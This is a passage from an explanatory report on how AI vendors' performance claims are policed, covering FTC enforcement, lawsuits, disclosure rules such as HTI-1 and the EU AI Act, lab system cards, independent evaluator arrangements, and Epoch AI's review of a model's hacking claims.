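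These figures are low partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its main statute. DLA Piper notes that to win money from CMG without a settlement, the agency would have had to obtain a final order in its own proceedings and then file a second case in federal court. It can impose large penalties, of up to $53,088 for each further violation, only once an order is in place. DoNotPay and Workado therefore risk much larger penalties for a second offense than other vendors do for a first.

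Delay weakens deterrence further, because a founder who expects to sell the company within two years may never face the consequences. In the four FTC cases, the agency acted about two and a half to three years after the claim was in use. California's State Bar had opened an investigation of DoNotPay in November 2021, and the company's chief executive promised in January 2022 to stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan, but the FTC found it still in the company's advertising in late 2023. Workado had stopped making its accuracy claim about ten months before the FTC announced its case.

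Competitors can act faster than regulators. Under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising, a company can sue a rival without waiting for a regulator, and a judge can halt a campaign before the trial. If a maker calls a product "AI-powered" and it has no AI, the court can presume that customers were deceived. The company suing has to show that the claim has harmed it or is likely to. Competitors usually know the technology well and lose sales directly to false claims, but those that exaggerate their own results may hesitate to sue.

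Customers can also sue together. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with people who had bought iPhones advertised with AI features that were not yet available. The settlement is about 270 times what CMG and its partners paid, but only about 0.06% of Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year. Spread over roughly 37 million phones, it comes to less than $7 each, although buyers who file a claim may receive between $25 and $95. It would be fairer to compare the settlement with the extra phone sales that the advertisements brought Apple, but outsiders cannot easily estimate those.

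The National Advertising Division, an industry body, reviews advertisements but has no legal power to punish advertisers. It has criticized edited demonstrations, features advertised before their release, and productivity claims based on users' impressions. The last criticism is sound, because software developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The division's decisions are public, so a buyer can search them for a vendor's name before signing a contract.

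Nobody seems to have measured how much enforcement reduces overclaiming overall. Legal research vendors softened their promises, but mostly after a university publicly tested their products. Publicity about a bad result can reach customers before they buy, whereas a refund comes afterwards.

### Duties to publish performance

The FTC's order in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) requires the company to describe its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim about how well a detection product works. Workado must also keep that evidence, and most of the order lasts 20 years. Customers will be able to compare a claim with the evidence for it. But the order applies only to Workado, so competitors with equally weak tests don't have to do the same.

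From January 2025, a US health department rule known as HTI-1 required makers of certified electronic health records to give customers a standard set of 31 items of information about the prediction tools they supplied. These included a tool's purpose, the data behind it, how its developer had tested it, and its measured performance. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of HTI-5, a broader rule meant to reduce the burden on software companies.

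HTI-1 was weaker than it looked, because vendors had to report results from outside data only if they had any, and they owed the information to customers, not the public. A vendor could also choose a favorable definition of the outcome, which can change an AUC considerably, as the sepsis studies showed. Small hospitals may not have anyone with the time to read 31 entries. Still, a hospital that finds the space for outside testing empty learns something important before buying, and completing the form takes little work for a vendor that has already done the tests.

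The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as AI in some medical devices. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, along with the metrics used and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A buyer could use this information to supply several of the details a testable claim needs. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

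The act does not set a minimum accuracy or specify a metric for most products, so a provider can comply with a poor tool if it describes the tool honestly. The duty was to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had argued that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. Until the duty applies, buyers can ask for the same information in their contracts.

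### What AI laboratories disclose

The leading AI companies usually publish a "system card" with each major model. The cards, which sometimes exceed 200 pages, include benchmark scores, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and examples of bad behavior found in testing. They are much more informative than advertising and often include findings that embarrass the company. But the company chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. A system card also describes the model, while a hospital or law firm often buys another vendor's product built on that model, with different instructions and data.

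A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish reports when they release powerful new models, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law focuses on catastrophic risks, a developer can comply without publishing anything about how often its model makes mistakes in office work.

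Two companies have recently let outsiders examine their work from within. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, and other evaluators with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
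| Access | Like an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but other evaluators have more limited rights | Each organization publishes independently |
| Company's control | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's staff at Anthropic can probably follow an unexpected problem further than reviewers limited to an agreed scope, which may exclude the area where the problem lies. OpenAI's advantage is that it has four organizations with different methods. They are less likely to share a blind spot, and each can notice if another has been too lenient.

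Redaction is reasonable when a report would reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage was harmless, so evaluators should state how much the company removed and whether the removal affects their conclusions. Delays are also a problem, because models improve so quickly that a report published three months late may describe a model customers have already stopped using.

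Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank examiners have a legal right to enter and the bank cannot dismiss them. Both AI companies admitted their evaluators voluntarily. An organization that depends on continued access has some reason to avoid offending the company that grants it, even if its contract lets it publish freely.

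Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claim without special access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release is also a claim that it is extremely capable, even if the warning is sincere. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

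Epoch assessed two parts of hacking separately. It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack, and this put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, so Epoch confirmed part of Anthropic's claim and left the rest open. The distinction matters to a company that wants to use such a model to secure its own software, because the company has to find flaws before exploiting them can help it decide which to repair first. Epoch had to rely on what Anthropic and others had chosen to publish, but readers could examine the same evidence.
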